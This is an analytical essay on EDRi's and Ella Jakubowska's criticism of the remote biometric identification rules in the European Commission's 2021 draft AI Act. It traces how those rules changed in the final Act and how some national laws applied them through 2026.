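# Ella Jakubowska and EDRi's critique of the biometric rules in the European Commission's 2021 draft AI Act

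## What the Commission proposed and how EDRi responded

In 2021, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights organisations, objected that the exceptions to the European Commission's proposed ban on police facial recognition were so broad that the ban might achieve little. EDRi also objected that the ban covered only live identification, so police could still run recorded footage through a face database later. It also criticised the ban for applying only to law enforcement, not to companies or other public authorities such as schools and local councils.

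The ban was part of the draft AI Act, which the Commission, the EU's executive, published on 21 April 2021 as COM(2021) 206. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still had to amend and agree on the text, and EDRi addressed most of its criticism to them.

Ella Jakubowska handled biometrics at EDRi, as a policy and campaigns officer when the draft appeared and as a policy adviser by late May. Social Europe's profile *Ella Jakubowska* later described her as leading the network's policy work on facial recognition and biometrics. Much of what EDRi published about the draft has no personal byline. Where a name appears on the main texts, it is usually that of Sarah Chander, EDRi's senior policy lead on AI.

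### What the campaign wanted before the draft

EDRi helped lead Reclaim Your Face, a coalition that began campaigning in October 2020 against what it called biometric mass surveillance. The coalition used the term for any indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted use of biometrics in public spaces, including systems that judge behaviour without identifying anyone. Statewatch's *New campaign demands EU-wide ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* relayed a Politico report on the launch, in which Jakubowska said the aim was to confront EU and national leaders with a public voice they could not ignore. Groups in five countries took part at the start, and by April 2021 the coalition had 60 members.

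Jakubowska set out the case in an article for Euronews, which EDRi reposted on 17 February 2021 as *Mass facial recognition is the apparatus of police states*. Citing EDRi's research, she wrote that more than half of EU countries were using facial recognition and similar tools in ways that conflicted with their human rights rules. Much of the article concerned systems that purportedly read emotion or intent, such as iBorderCTRL, an EU-funded trial of automated "lie detection" for travellers. She argued that such tools would deepen existing discrimination while making it appear scientifically neutral.

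The article marked the launch of a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition under EU law. EDRi (2021) explained that a million signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries, would oblige the Commission to meet the organisers and publish its reasons for acting or not acting. The Commission would not have to legislate. By the start of April the petition had a little over 43,500 signatures.

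On 1 April the campaigners wrote to Didier Reynders, the commissioner for justice. Statewatch's copy of the letter, *Seeking your support for a specific ban on biometric mass surveillance practices* (2021), lists 52 organisations, including EDRi, while ARTICLE 19's copy, *Open letter* (2021), gives the number as 51. The signatories wanted the coming law to ban explicitly, without exceptions, indiscriminate or arbitrarily targeted biometrics in publicly accessible spaces, because exemptions in existing data protection law had let such systems spread. They also asked for limits on every other use of AI that violates fundamental rights, and for a role for marginalised communities in writing the rules. They accepted that biometric uses that restrict rights without inherently violating them could continue if they were demonstrably necessary and proportionate.

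Jakubowska repeated the call on 19 April, two days before the Commission published its draft, in a joint interview with Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament in the Greens/EFA group. In Breyer and Jakubowska (2021), *Why we must stop biometric surveillance in the EU*, she said that police in France, Slovenia and the UK were already using biometrics to monitor protesters without a legal justification. Breyer did not expect the Commission to propose a ban. Officials had told Greens/EFA that only a small minority in the public consultation favoured a ban.

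### How remote biometric identification works

Both the campaign and the draft turned on remote biometric identification (RBI), which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a reference database. For faces, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. A camera films whoever is in view.
2. Software finds each face in the picture and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face.
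3. The software compares this template with those in a database, which may be a short police watchlist or a national identity register.
4. If two templates are similar enough, the system reports a match.

Two pictures of one person never produce exactly the same numbers, so a match is a judgement of likelihood. The operator has to choose how similar the numbers must be to count as a match. The steps are the same whether the pictures come from a live camera or from last month's recordings.

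Unlocking a phone with one's face uses similar software for a different purpose. The phone compares the user's face with a single stored template to confirm the user's claim to be the owner. In EDRi's *Phone unlocking vs biometric mass surveillance* (2023), Jakubowska called this verification and contrasted it with identification. Someone who unlocks a phone knows what is happening and has chosen it, whereas people can be identified just by walking past a camera and may never learn that it happened.

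Engineers call identification "one-to-many" matching. Jakubowska proposed "many-to-many" for remote biometric identification (RBI), because the system must scan every passer-by even when police are looking for one person. Her term is slightly inaccurate, since the software compares passers-by with the entries in the database and doesn't need to compare them with each other. But she is right that a camera cannot pick out the wanted face without processing the others. This point also led the campaign from its demand of 1 April, a ban on *indiscriminate* biometrics, to a ban on RBI as such. If RBI in a public place always processes everyone, then on EDRi's reasoning it is always indiscriminate, however narrow the search.

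### The text of 21 April

The Commission's draft covered RBI in both the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 and the list of high-risk systems in Annex III. High-risk systems were lawful if they met certain requirements. *Facial Recognition* (2021), a collection of extracts for a workshop that Professor Theodore Christakis organised that month, reproduces the relevant articles and recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law).

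Four definitions in Article 3 fixed the reach of the ban:

- **Article 3(36), RBI system.** An AI system for identifying people at a distance by comparing their biometric data with a reference database, where the user does not know beforehand whether the person will be present and can be identified.
- **Article 3(37), "real-time" RBI.** RBI in which capture, comparison and identification all happen without significant delay. Short delays still counted as real time, so that nobody could escape the rules by waiting a moment.
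- **Article 3(38), "post" RBI.** All other RBI, such as a search of recorded camera footage. It is also known as retrospective RBI.
- **Article 3(39), publicly accessible space.** Any physical place open to the public, whoever owns it and even if entry requires a ticket. Recital 9 gave streets, shops, cinemas and most transport infrastructure as examples, and left out homes, offices, factories and everything online.

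Article 5(1)(d) prohibited the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, unless it was strictly necessary for one of three purposes: searching for victims of crime, preventing an attack or a threat to life, or finding suspects in listed offences. Each use needed authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, though in urgent cases the authorisation could come afterwards.

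None of the three exceptions would have applied automatically. Under Article 5(4), a member state that wanted its police to use live RBI had to provide for this in national law, with detailed rules on authorisation and supervision. The law had to specify which of the purposes and offences it covered, and it could cover only some of them. In a country that passed no such law, the ban on live police use would have been complete. The draft would have been stricter there than the existing Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice authorities, which permits them to process biometric data where strictly necessary. Under Recital 23, police could not have relied on that directive to use live RBI in public places.

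Annex III covered all remote biometric identification (RBI) outside Article 5(1)(d), listing both real-time and retrospective systems as high-risk, whoever used them. These systems had to log when they ran, which database they searched and what input led to a match. At least two people had to confirm an identification before anyone acted on it. General data protection law continued to apply.

| Who | When | Where | Treatment in the 2021 draft |
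|---|---|---|---|
| Law enforcement | Live | Publicly accessible physical spaces | Ban, with three exceptions available only through national law |
| Law enforcement | Live | Private premises, online | No ban; high-risk requirements |
| Law enforcement | Later, from recordings | Anywhere | No ban; high-risk requirements |
| Companies and other public authorities | Live or later | Anywhere | No ban; high-risk requirements |

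### The response, April to August 2021

EDRi issued a press release, *EU's AI proposal must go further to prevent surveillance and discrimination* (2021), on the day the proposal was published. It quotes Chander, and Lotte Houwing of the Dutch member group Bits of Freedom, but does not mention Jakubowska. EDRi called the police ban a significant step and credited the Commission with requiring both national legislation and case-by-case authorisation. It objected that the ban did not cover local governments or corporations and that the exceptions would give police loopholes. The press release contains no objection to the treatment of recorded footage.

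The Reclaim Your Face coalition made that objection the same day in an unsigned statement, *European Commission proposal for new AI Regulation*. It also criticised the limitation to law enforcement, the vague wording, and exceptions that "could seriously undermine the purpose of the prohibition". It further objected that the draft permitted biometric categorisation, the sorting of people by traits such as ethnicity or sexual orientation on the basis of their bodily features. Seven people from member organisations commented below the statement, again including Houwing but not Jakubowska.

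The coalition welcomed recital 18, where the Commission had written that live police identification could affect the private life of much of the population and leave people feeling constantly watched, which was close to the campaign's own language. From this the coalition concluded that the Commission was contradicting itself by allowing practices it had already acknowledged to be incompatible with fundamental rights. The Commission did not go that far in the recitals. It called live RBI "particularly intrusive" but took the view in recital 19 that a substantial public interest outweighed the risks in three situations. The Commission may have struck this balance badly, but it contradicted itself only if one already believes, as the campaigners did, that no purpose could justify the practice.

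EDRi's newsletter of 22 April carried an unsigned article, *New AI law proposal calls out harms of biometric mass surveillance* (2021), which made the same three objections and described the proposal as a "small but significant step". It also mentioned that 62 MEPs had called for a full ban the week before, after a draft leaked.

EDRi then published a longer analysis, *EU's AI law needs major changes to prevent discrimination and mass surveillance*, with Chander's name at the foot. It listed the exceptions, the omission of other actors and the omission of retrospective use as three numbered gaps, and asked legislators to stop distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable forms of RBI. It again acknowledged the national opt-in. EDRi also welcomed a rule that developers could not certify their own RBI systems, which was too generous. The Commission did promise outside assessment for RBI in its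 explanatory memorandum, but Article 43(1) allowed a developer that had fully applied the relevant harmonised standards to choose an internal check instead, as the flow chart in *Facial Recognition* shows.

Jakubowska made most of her own comments on the draft in the weeks after that. On 21 May she published *The urgent need to #reclaimyourface* (2021) on the website about:intel, as part of its debate *Should we ban the use of automated video-surveillance?* She described the draft as "tentative first steps towards a true ban" that came nowhere near protecting people's rights. Most of the essay defends a ban on principle. She argued that the EU allows the sale of medicines and pesticides under controls but prohibits some substances, such as certain asbestos compounds, because no control makes them safe. In her view, remote facial recognition should be prohibited for the same reason, since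 its purpose is to remove anonymity. She considered searches of existing footage part of the same threat. She told Verdict, a technology magazine, that the restrictions were "a limited win" in a proposal that fell very short on fundamental rights.

In June the EU's data protection authorities called for a general ban on facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces. Meyer (2021), in *Europe's privacy regulators call for a ban on facial recognition*, quoted Jakubowska's reaction. She called their opinion "clear proof" of a grave and disproportionate intrusion, and the new law a chance for a "true ban". She also criticised the "exceptions and loopholes" in existing law that had let police, other public authorities and companies adopt the technology. She does not discuss the draft's own exceptions one by one in any of these three pieces. EDRi does, and it published its most detailed version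 of that argument in August.

EDRi's *European Commission adoption consultation* (2021), submitted on 3 August, names no author but thanks 13 organisations for their contributions. EDRi still welcomed the principle that some uses of AI are unacceptable, but it criticised the biometric rules more harshly than before, warning that Article 5 risked becoming a "blueprint" for biometric mass surveillance. It argued that the Commission itself did not regard the rule as a real ban, because the explanatory memorandum refers to the RBI rules as "specific restrictions and safeguards". This evidence is thin, since the Commission described live police use elsewhere in the same memorandum as prohibited apart from limited exceptions.

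EDRi's stronger objection was that the draft prohibited the *use* of live RBI but not its development, sale or installation. A city could therefore buy the cameras, software and databases, maintain them, and switch on identification once it received authorisation. EDRi expected governments that had paid for such systems to look for reasons to use them.

The submission also sets out the final form of EDRi's demand, which was that the law prohibit all RBI in publicly accessible spaces, live or retrospective, by any public or private actor and for any purpose, "without exceptions". EDRi wanted online spaces to count as publicly accessible too, so that the ban would cover databases built from photographs on social media. It also adopted the data protection authorities' call for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in such places, including gait and voice as well as faces.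 Narrower exceptions or stricter authorisation would have answered some of EDRi's criticisms of Article 5 but would not have met this demand.

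## The exceptions for police

EDRi's case against the police exceptions rests on three premises:

1. Live RBI in public places is a grave intrusion on fundamental rights, as the Commission itself accepted in recital 18.
2. The exceptions that would let police use it anyway are broad.
3. The safeguards attached to those exceptions are weak.

From these EDRi concluded in August 2021 that the law "may not be able to substantively prevent any law enforcement use" of live RBI.

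Hardly anyone disputes that live RBI is intrusive. The Commission noted in recital 18 that it can make people feel constantly watched, and that a live match has immediate effects, leaving little chance to check or correct it. But EU law lets governments restrict privacy when necessary and proportionate, so even a grave intrusion can be lawful. EDRi therefore also needs the other two premises, unless it argues instead that no exception could ever be acceptable.

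### How broad the exceptions were

In recital 19 the Commission called the three situations "exhaustively listed and narrowly defined". The list was exhaustive, but some of the situations were defined more broadly than others.

Police could have searched for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children. EDRi argued that the word "potential" would let police use the mere possibility of a crime to justify perpetual and untargeted scanning. But EDRi overlooked the word "specific", which would have required police to look for a particular person. A general wish to protect anyone who might become a victim at a railway station would not have qualified. EDRi was right that police would not have had to show that a crime had taken place. The Commission's slides on the draft, *Rules on biometrics in the AI proposal*, extend the exception to missing persons "where crime cannot be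 excluded", which could describe a large share of disappearances.

The exception for threats has the tightest wording, and EDRi did not criticise it individually. A threat to life or physical safety had to be specific, substantial and imminent. The wording leaves unclear whether a terrorist attack also had to be imminent. The Commission's slides also apply this exception to vulnerable missing people who urgently need medication.

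By far the widest exception covered suspects in 32 categories of offence, which the Commission took from the 2002 law on the European Arrest Warrant. The offence also had to carry a custodial sentence with "a maximum period of at least three years" in the country concerned. This refers to the highest sentence a court could impose, so an offence punishable by anything from a fine to three years in prison would have qualified, even if most offenders never went to prison. European Law Blog's *Pre-Market Requirements, Prior Authorisation and Lex Specialis* describes the condition less precisely, as a custodial sentence of at least three years, which sounds much stricter.

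EDRi called this a "potentially very low bar" and gave as examples counterfeiting currency, forging administrative documents and trafficking in endangered plants. *Facial Recognition-Related Provisions in the Draft AI Regulation* reproduces the list, which contains all three, as well as swindling, product piracy and helping people to enter or stay in a country without authorisation. EDRi did not mention the sentencing threshold in this passage, though it would have excluded forgery in any country that punishes it lightly. The Commission acknowledged in recital 19 that live identification would be far more necessary for some of the 32 offences than for others. Since each use had to be strictly necessary, a request to scan a city centre for someone who forges parking permits ought to have failed. But the list itself did not exclude such a request, so the decision would have been left to whoever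 ruled on it.

EDRi also objected that the draft assumed facial recognition was useful for prosecuting people. It cited a 2019 Dutch case in which the court acquitted the defendant because a facial recognition match did not meet the burden of proof. The case suggests that a match alone may not be enough to convict someone, but a match could still help police find a suspect, whose identity they can then confirm by other means.

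Even on a broad reading, the exceptions left some police uses prohibited. European Law Blog gives two examples: identifying people because they are taking part in a protest, and looking for suspects in offences outside the list.

### Authorisation and urgent use

The judge or independent authority could approve a request only if "objective evidence or clear indications" showed that the use was necessary and proportionate. The judge or authority had to consider the harm that might follow if police did not use the system, and how using it would affect the rights of everyone concerned. Each use also needed limits on time, place and the people covered.

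The Commission's slides present these conditions as layers: a national law, one of the three purposes, an authorisation, and confirmation of any match by two experts. Article 14(5) required two "natural persons" rather than experts, although recital 48 called for overseers with suitable competence and training. This last layer helps a person whom the system has wrongly matched, provided that the two checkers do more than agree with the software, but it does not protect people whom the system scans without reporting a match.

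EDRi based much of its criticism of the procedure on the work of Nóra Ni Loideain, who directs the Information Law & Policy Centre at the University of London. She objected that "clear indications" set a lower evidential standard than "objective evidence", and that Article 5(3) required the use to be "necessary" while Article 5(1)(d) required it to be "strictly necessary". This inconsistency was a plain drafting fault. EDRi added that the "clear indications" would come from the police, who have an interest in using the system. The same is true of any warrant application, but it makes a low standard of evidence more worrying.

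Ni Loideain also thought that requiring the authority to consider the harm that might follow from a refusal was coercive, because it effectively reversed the burden of proof. This criticism goes too far. The same paragraph also required the authority to consider the consequences for people's rights, and Article 5(3) allowed it to approve a request only if the evidence satisfied it. Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University who defended the draft on the EU Law Analysis blog, reads the provision as leaving the burden with the police, and the text supports this reading.

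Her comparison with *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, is more damaging to the draft. The court limited the live collection of phone location data to people suspected, for a valid reason, of involvement in terrorism, and required prior review by a court or independent body. The Commission proposed to allow live RBI for purposes well beyond terrorism. Live RBI may also be more intrusive than phone tracking, because it processes the data of everyone nearby, which tracking one suspect's phone need not do.

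Police could start without authorisation in "a duly justified situation of urgency", a condition EDRi considered so vague that governments might rely on it routinely. EDRi also doubted that authorising bodies would always resist political pressure, and pointed to a pending case before the European Court of Human Rights about the supervision of surveillance in Poland. Recital 21 defined urgency as situations where it was effectively and objectively impossible to obtain authorisation first, and required police to keep the use to the absolute minimum. Ni Loideain accepted this part of the procedure as consistent with European case law. But under Article 5(3), police could have finished a search before anyone ruled on whether it was lawful. The article set no deadline for requesting authorisation afterwards and did not specify what should happen if the authority refused.

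The Commission had considered a stricter procedure. Christakis and Becuywe (2021), in *Facial Recognition in the Draft European AI Regulation*, describe a leaked earlier version under which the authority would have published a summary of the planned use for at least 15 working days of public comment. It would also have notified two EU-level boards, which under one option could have objected. Participants in the workshop the paper reports on, which Commission officials attended, said these steps had seemed too burdensome. A three-week wait would have been useless in a kidnapping, but more practical for deployments that police plan well in advance, such as at a large public event.

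### Whether the draft tightened existing law

Defenders of the draft could reply that it was stricter than the Law Enforcement Directive even in countries that adopted the exceptions. Unlike the directive, the draft prohibited some uses outright and required case-by-case authorisation by an outside body, according to European Law Blog.

EDRi worried that governments might treat the new exceptions as permission in their own right, weakening the directive. The Commission had partly anticipated this, writing in recital 23 that the regulation was not intended to supply a legal basis for processing personal data. A government that wanted to use an exception therefore had to make its own rules. But "national law" did not necessarily mean an act of parliament. Christakis and Becuywe note that under the directive's recital 33 a ministerial measure can be enough, if the country's constitution allows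 it.

As written, the draft was therefore stricter than the directive. EDRi's conclusion that the draft might not prevent any police use goes further than the text supports, even for a country that adopted every exception. It is easier to defend the claim that, in such a country, the ban's effect would have depended heavily on how strictly judges and other authorities applied the necessity test.

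The limits of the EU's legal powers also gave the Commission a reason to leave the choice to governments. Participants in the April 2021 workshop stressed that member states had kept their powers over national security and most policing. Several governments, including those of France and Denmark, had told the Commission that facial recognition in public places could be justified under strict conditions. In the public consultation, 28% of respondents supported a general ban, more than the small minority that officials had described to Greens/EFA.

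### Scanning everyone to find one person

EDRi's more basic objection, which led it to demand a full ban, was that the system processes every passer-by. EDRi therefore called the draft's reference to a "targeted" search fallacious. This objection does not depend on the length of the offence list or the quality of the judges. In 2023, Jakubowska applied it to the exception for suspects in *The EU wants to make facial recognition history*, writing that there was "simply no way" to search for them without processing every passer-by.

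The Commission used "targeted" to describe whom police are looking for, whereas EDRi used it to describe whose faces the system processes. Limits on time and place reduce the number of people scanned, and a short watchlist reduces the number who can produce a match, but the system still scans everyone who walks past the camera while it is running.

Gikay did not think this justified a full ban. Gikay argued that most fundamental rights allow restrictions for a specific and legitimate purpose, provided that the authority proves to an independent body that they are necessary and proportionate. In Gikay's view, the draft followed this model. Gikay also argued that live RBI would change little in practice. Germany alone had an estimated 5.2 million surveillance cameras in 2021, and people already tolerate extensive tracking by technology companies.

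The argument from existing cameras is the weaker part of this defence. Remote biometric identification can name strangers whom an ordinary camera only records. If cameras are already everywhere, this difference matters more, because police can start identifying people without building much that is new. Tolerance of commercial tracking does not show that police should have a similar power.

The argument from proportionality is harder to answer. Jakubowska replied in the same article that one cannot "safeguard the violation of a fundamental human right". But this assumes that every use is a violation, which is the point in dispute. If scanning a bystander briefly and discarding the result is an interference that a serious enough purpose can justify, safeguards are what the law should require. EDRi has to show that no purpose can outweigh the effect on everyone else, including people who stay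 away from a protest or a clinic, and better drafting of the exceptions would not resolve that disagreement.

### False matches and base rates

EDRi also cited the "base rate fallacy", the mistake of judging a match by the system's accuracy while ignoring how few people in a crowd are wanted. It included this in its argument that RBI is probabilistic and can never identify anyone conclusively, but the two points are separate. Even a system that rarely makes mistakes can produce mostly false matches if nearly everyone it scans is not wanted.

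In a hypothetical example, a system scans 100,000 passers-by, 10 of whom are wanted. It detects 90% of the wanted people, which gives 9 true matches. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 99,990 people, which gives about 100 false matches.

| Invented example | False alarms at 0.1% | False alarms at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| True matches | 9 | 9 |
| False matches | About 100 | About 1 |
| Share of matches that are correct | About 8% | About 90% |

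Only about one in twelve of the less accurate system's matches is correct, although its false-alarm rate sounds negligible. If that rate is a hundred times lower, most matches are correct. The objection is still stronger for searches with very few targets. If the crowd contained only one missing child, even the better system would produce about one false match, with a 90% chance of finding the child.

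The checks by two people would catch some false matches before police acted on them. The errors may also be more common for some groups than for others. Gikay, who opposes a full ban, cites a 2019 study that found false identifications were 10 to 100 times more common for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. The risk for some of the people scanned can therefore be much higher than the average rate.

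This argument weakens as accuracy improves, so lawmakers would need to revisit a ban that rested on it alone with each generation of software. The objection to scanning everyone applies at any level of accuracy, because a system that never made a mistake would still process every passer-by and would be more effective at following people through a city.

### From Parliament's ban to the final Act

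In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban live facial recognition in public spaces without the Commission's exceptions. National governments wanted to keep exceptions, and by the autumn Jakubowska was warning that Parliament might accept "narrow" ones. She pointed to Serbia, whose government had twice tried to use the Commission's wording to legalise thousands of facial recognition cameras. Serbia is outside the EU and the attempts had not succeeded, so the example is evidence of how a government might use the exceptions but doesn't show how EU courts would interpret them.

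Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* reports that the negotiators agreed on a text in December 2023 that departed from Parliament's position. The final Act kept the exceptions, with several changes, in Article 5(1)(h), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces.

| | 2021 draft | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and missing people | Specific potential victims of any crime, including missing children | Specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; any missing person |
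| Terrorism | Prevention of an attack | A "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable" threat |
| Suspects | 32 offences, maximum sentence of at least three years | 16 offences, maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Urgent use | No deadline for requesting authorisation | Request within 24 hours; police must stop and delete the data if refused |

The lawmakers answered part of EDRi's criticism. According to the Official Journal of the European Union (2024), the new list is based on the original 32 offences. It leaves out counterfeiting and document forgery but keeps environmental crime. Police must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, register the system and notify the authorities of each use. They may use live RBI only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person, and may not make a decision that harms someone legally based on a match alone.

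Other changes widened the exceptions. A search for a missing person no longer needs any connection with crime, and a terrorist threat need only be foreseeable. The Act also left problems in place by keeping the phrase "clear indications" and the duty to consider the harm of not using the system. In *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas point out that the 16 offences have no common European definition, so police in one country may be able to search for a suspect when police in another cannot. EDRi acknowledged in *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* (2024) that the Act prohibits live police use in principle, but called the exceptions wide and the law a step towards legalising the practice.

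The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, although the rules for enforcing it did not apply until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. The Commission issued guidelines the same week, but they are not binding, as Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* notes. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the guidelines call for two separate assessments, one of the system's effect on fundamental rights and one of whether the particular use is necessary and proportionate. Two trained people must each verify a match before police act on it. The guidelines also leave a gap for countries that treat the search for missing people as an administrative matter, because the search then falls outside the police ban and under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law.

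### National laws by late 2026

Sweden has authorised live RBI nationally. According to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, the law took effect on 1 July 2026. It covers victims of certain crimes, missing people who may be victims of crime, imminent threats, and suspects or convicted offenders in serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. A prosecutor or court must give permission, and in urgent cases police have 24 hours to apply. The role of prosecutors may prove contentious, since the final Act requires permission from a judicial or independent administrative authority.

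In Germany, the state of Hesse acted earlier, with its *Gesetz zur Stärkung der Inneren Sicherheit in Hessen* (2024). Police began testing live facial recognition in Frankfurt's station district in July 2025, with six cameras, and have since extended the test to two more locations. The state government reported in its *Sieben-Punkte-Plan für das Frankfurter Bahnhofsviertel* (2026) that the technology had identified a missing girl in October 2025 and that police had then taken her into care. It gave no figures for false matches or for the number of people scanned. Lower Saxony, Saxony and Schleswig-Holstein have introduced bills of their own.

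Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* describes Hungarian amendments passed in 2025 that effectively outlawed LGBTQ assemblies and allowed police to use facial recognition against people who attend them. EDRi's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* argues that the Hungarian system meets the Act's definition of real-time use and is therefore already illegal. If so, Hungary is disregarding the ban rather than using its exceptions.

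In December 2025, the civil liberties organisation GFF filed a lawsuit over the Frankfurt cameras with Doña Carmen, a support centre for sex workers. GFF says in *Large-scale AI-supported video surveillance in Frankfurt city center* that one camera points directly at the centre's entrance. Women seeking help there, some of them victims of the exploitation the system is meant to combat, cannot tell when the facial recognition is on. In its statement of claim, *Klagebegründung an das Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt am Main* (2026), GFF argues that Hesse's rules on human oversight and reporting are not detailed enough for Article 5, and that the state's power to act without prior authorisation in urgent cases does not meet EU requirements. GFF wants the case to reach the EU's Court of Justice, which could clarify what the Act requires.

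## Identification from recorded footage

Under the 2021 draft, the same police search could fall inside or outside the ban depending on how soon after filming officers carried it out. Identification after "a significant delay" fell outside the ban, but the Commission did not say how many minutes or hours that meant.

Recital 8 of the draft gave a second way to distinguish real-time from retrospective systems. Real-time systems use live or "near-live" material, while retrospective systems use pictures or footage that existed before police used the system on the people shown. This test can conflict with the one in Article 3(37), which counted "limited short delays" as real time. If an officer films a march, stops recording and runs the clip through a database ten minutes later, the footage existed before the search, but the delay might still be short enough to count as real time.

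The final Act keeps the distinction, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines partly settle the problem. EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary* quotes the passage under which a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera filmed them. So ten minutes is probably a significant delay at a station exit, but perhaps not at a rally where the crowd stays all afternoon.

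### Why the Commission treated live use as worse

Of the harms the Commission listed in recital 18, only the immediate effect of a live match and the lack of time to check it clearly depend on speed. If the system matches someone on a railway platform, officers may stop that person within minutes. An investigator with a recording can compare the pictures again and look for other evidence first. The other harms can arise with live or recorded footage. For example, people may stay away from an assembly even if they expect police to go through the footage a week later.

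In August 2021, EDRi called the distinction between live and retrospective identification "fundamentally arbitrary". It argued that the delay is irrelevant to fundamental rights, since people lose their anonymity whether police identify them in a second or a month later. It added that retrospective use can be more invasive, because police can pool footage from many places and times. Recordings can show where someone has been and with whom, not just where they are now. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification* (2023) includes journalists meeting sources and people visiting LGBTQI+ venues among its examples. Police can also search old footage for someone who drew their interest only later. How far back they can search depends on how long camera operators keep their recordings, which the draft did not regulate.

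Jakubowska made this argument in April 2023 in a Euronews article, *Retrospective facial recognition surveillance conceals human rights abuses in plain sight*, written with Hajira Maryam and Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International. In response to the Commission's claim that extra time reduces the risks, they wrote that the extra time does nothing to restore anonymity and creates new problems.

Their main example is the case of "Mr H". After a burglary at a French logistics company in 2019, police ran security footage against a government database of 8 million facial images, and the system listed 200 possible suspects. Police picked out Mr H and charged him without physical evidence linking him to the crime. The court refused to let his lawyer see how the system had compiled the list, and sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Jakubowska and colleagues do not establish that he was innocent.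 But nearly everyone else on the list must have been innocent, so it matters a great deal how police chose him.

Other cases in the article involve mistaken identifications. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested Robert Williams for a theft someone else had committed. Randall Reid was jailed over a robbery in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. In the Netherlands, football clubs' use of facial recognition led to a fine for a supporter who had not attended the game. In each case there was time to check the match, but the mistake was not caught before the person was arrested or fined. This is good evidence against relying on delay as a safeguard, although the American police were not working under the draft's rule that two people must confirm a match.

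Police identified Dwreck Ingram, a Black Lives Matter organiser in New York, from footage after a protest and then spent four hours at his apartment without a warrant. The system had identified him correctly, so a more accurate one would not have helped. EDRi had this kind of harm in mind when it called the delay between recording and identification irrelevant.

### One protest, two searches

Suppose police film a protest where some marchers block a road, an offence that carries only a fine. The police want to identify those marchers using a database of identity photographs.

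Under the draft Act, police who matched marchers' faces against a database while the march was blocking a road would break the ban on real-time identification. Blocking a road is not one of the 32 listed offences and does not carry a long enough sentence, so even a country that had adopted every exception could not have authorised the search. Article 5 would not apply at all if police ran the same footage through the same database a week later.

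| Rule in the 2021 draft | Faces matched during the protest | Same footage matched a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purposes | Three, if national law adopts them | No list |
| Authorisation by an outside body | For each use; afterwards if urgent | None |
| Limits on time, place and people | Yes | None |
| Logs, and confirmation by two people | Yes | Yes |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 10 | Gives way to the stricter rules in Article 5 | Applies, with its test of strict necessity |

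The draft's rules for high-risk systems would still have applied to the later search. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, police also needed a national law that specified what data would be processed and for what purposes. A court might well find that identifying people over a small fine is not strictly necessary.

The main difference was that police would normally have needed approval from a judge or an independent authority before a live search, but the draft let them decide for themselves whether a retrospective search was necessary, unless national law required a warrant. A regulator or court might review that decision later, if anyone found out about it. EDRi was therefore right that the restrictions in Article 5(2) and (3) did not cover recordings, and this was a serious gap.

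### A ban on both, or safeguards for both

If the delay makes no difference to people's rights, the law should treat live and retrospective identification alike, but it could do so without banning both. EDRi wants both banned because it already holds that live RBI can never be proportionate. Someone who would let police use live RBI to find a kidnapped child, with a judge's permission, could accept EDRi's argument about delay and conclude only that police should need the same permission to search recordings.

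The two uses are also not always equally intrusive. In the draft, retrospective RBI covered both identifying everyone in a crowd and searching for one burglar from a single still. EDRi's objection to scanning everyone applies in full when police run a whole crowd through a database, but when they search for the burglar, they can select one face and ignore the other people in the footage. The software still compares that face with everyone in the database, possibly millions of people, but it reveals nothing about the movements of those it does not match.

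A ban without exceptions would rule out the burglar search and even a similar search after a murder. Jakubowska and her co-authors evidently accept this, since Mr H's case began with a search for the perpetrators of one crime. But their evidence about errors and secrecy in such cases mostly supports disclosure to the defence and a rule that a match alone is not enough. Their evidence about protesters better supports a prohibition, at least on searches of whole crowds.

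### Clearview AI and online spaces

The American company Clearview AI built its database by scraping, which means collecting pictures from the web automatically with software. It offered searches of the database to police forces in Europe and elsewhere. An officer submits a photograph, and Clearview's search software looks for the same face in the database.

It is not obvious how the draft applied to social media comparison. The Commission's slides, *Rules on biometrics in the AI proposal*, list "social media comparison (Clearview)" as outside the AI Act but subject to the Law Enforcement Directive, without giving a reason. Yet they classify comparing faces from CCTV, body cameras or mobile phones with a reference database as remote biometric identification, and the definition in Article 3(36) did not depend on where the database came from. If police submitted a CCTV still to Clearview, the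 search seems to fit that definition and should have been high-risk. It is less clear that police would be identifying anyone "at a distance" if the picture came from, for example, a suspect's own profile page.

The Commission did not count online spaces as publicly accessible because they are not physical places. EDRi warned that the Act might therefore fail to stop companies from scraping pictures to build databases like Clearview's. It asked legislators to widen the definition of publicly accessible spaces and extend the prohibition to scraped data.

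Changing the definition would have achieved little by itself, because Article 5(1)(d) banned live identification by police, and Clearview is a company that collects its pictures in advance. EDRi's request to cover the scraped data addressed this problem more directly.

Data protection law had already dealt with Clearview to some extent, as the Commission could point out. Jakubowska and her co-authors acknowledge that Italian and Greek regulators fined the company millions of euros for scraping faces without a legal basis, and that Swedish regulators fined the national police for using Clearview unlawfully. But the fines came after Clearview had collected the pictures and Swedish police had searched them.

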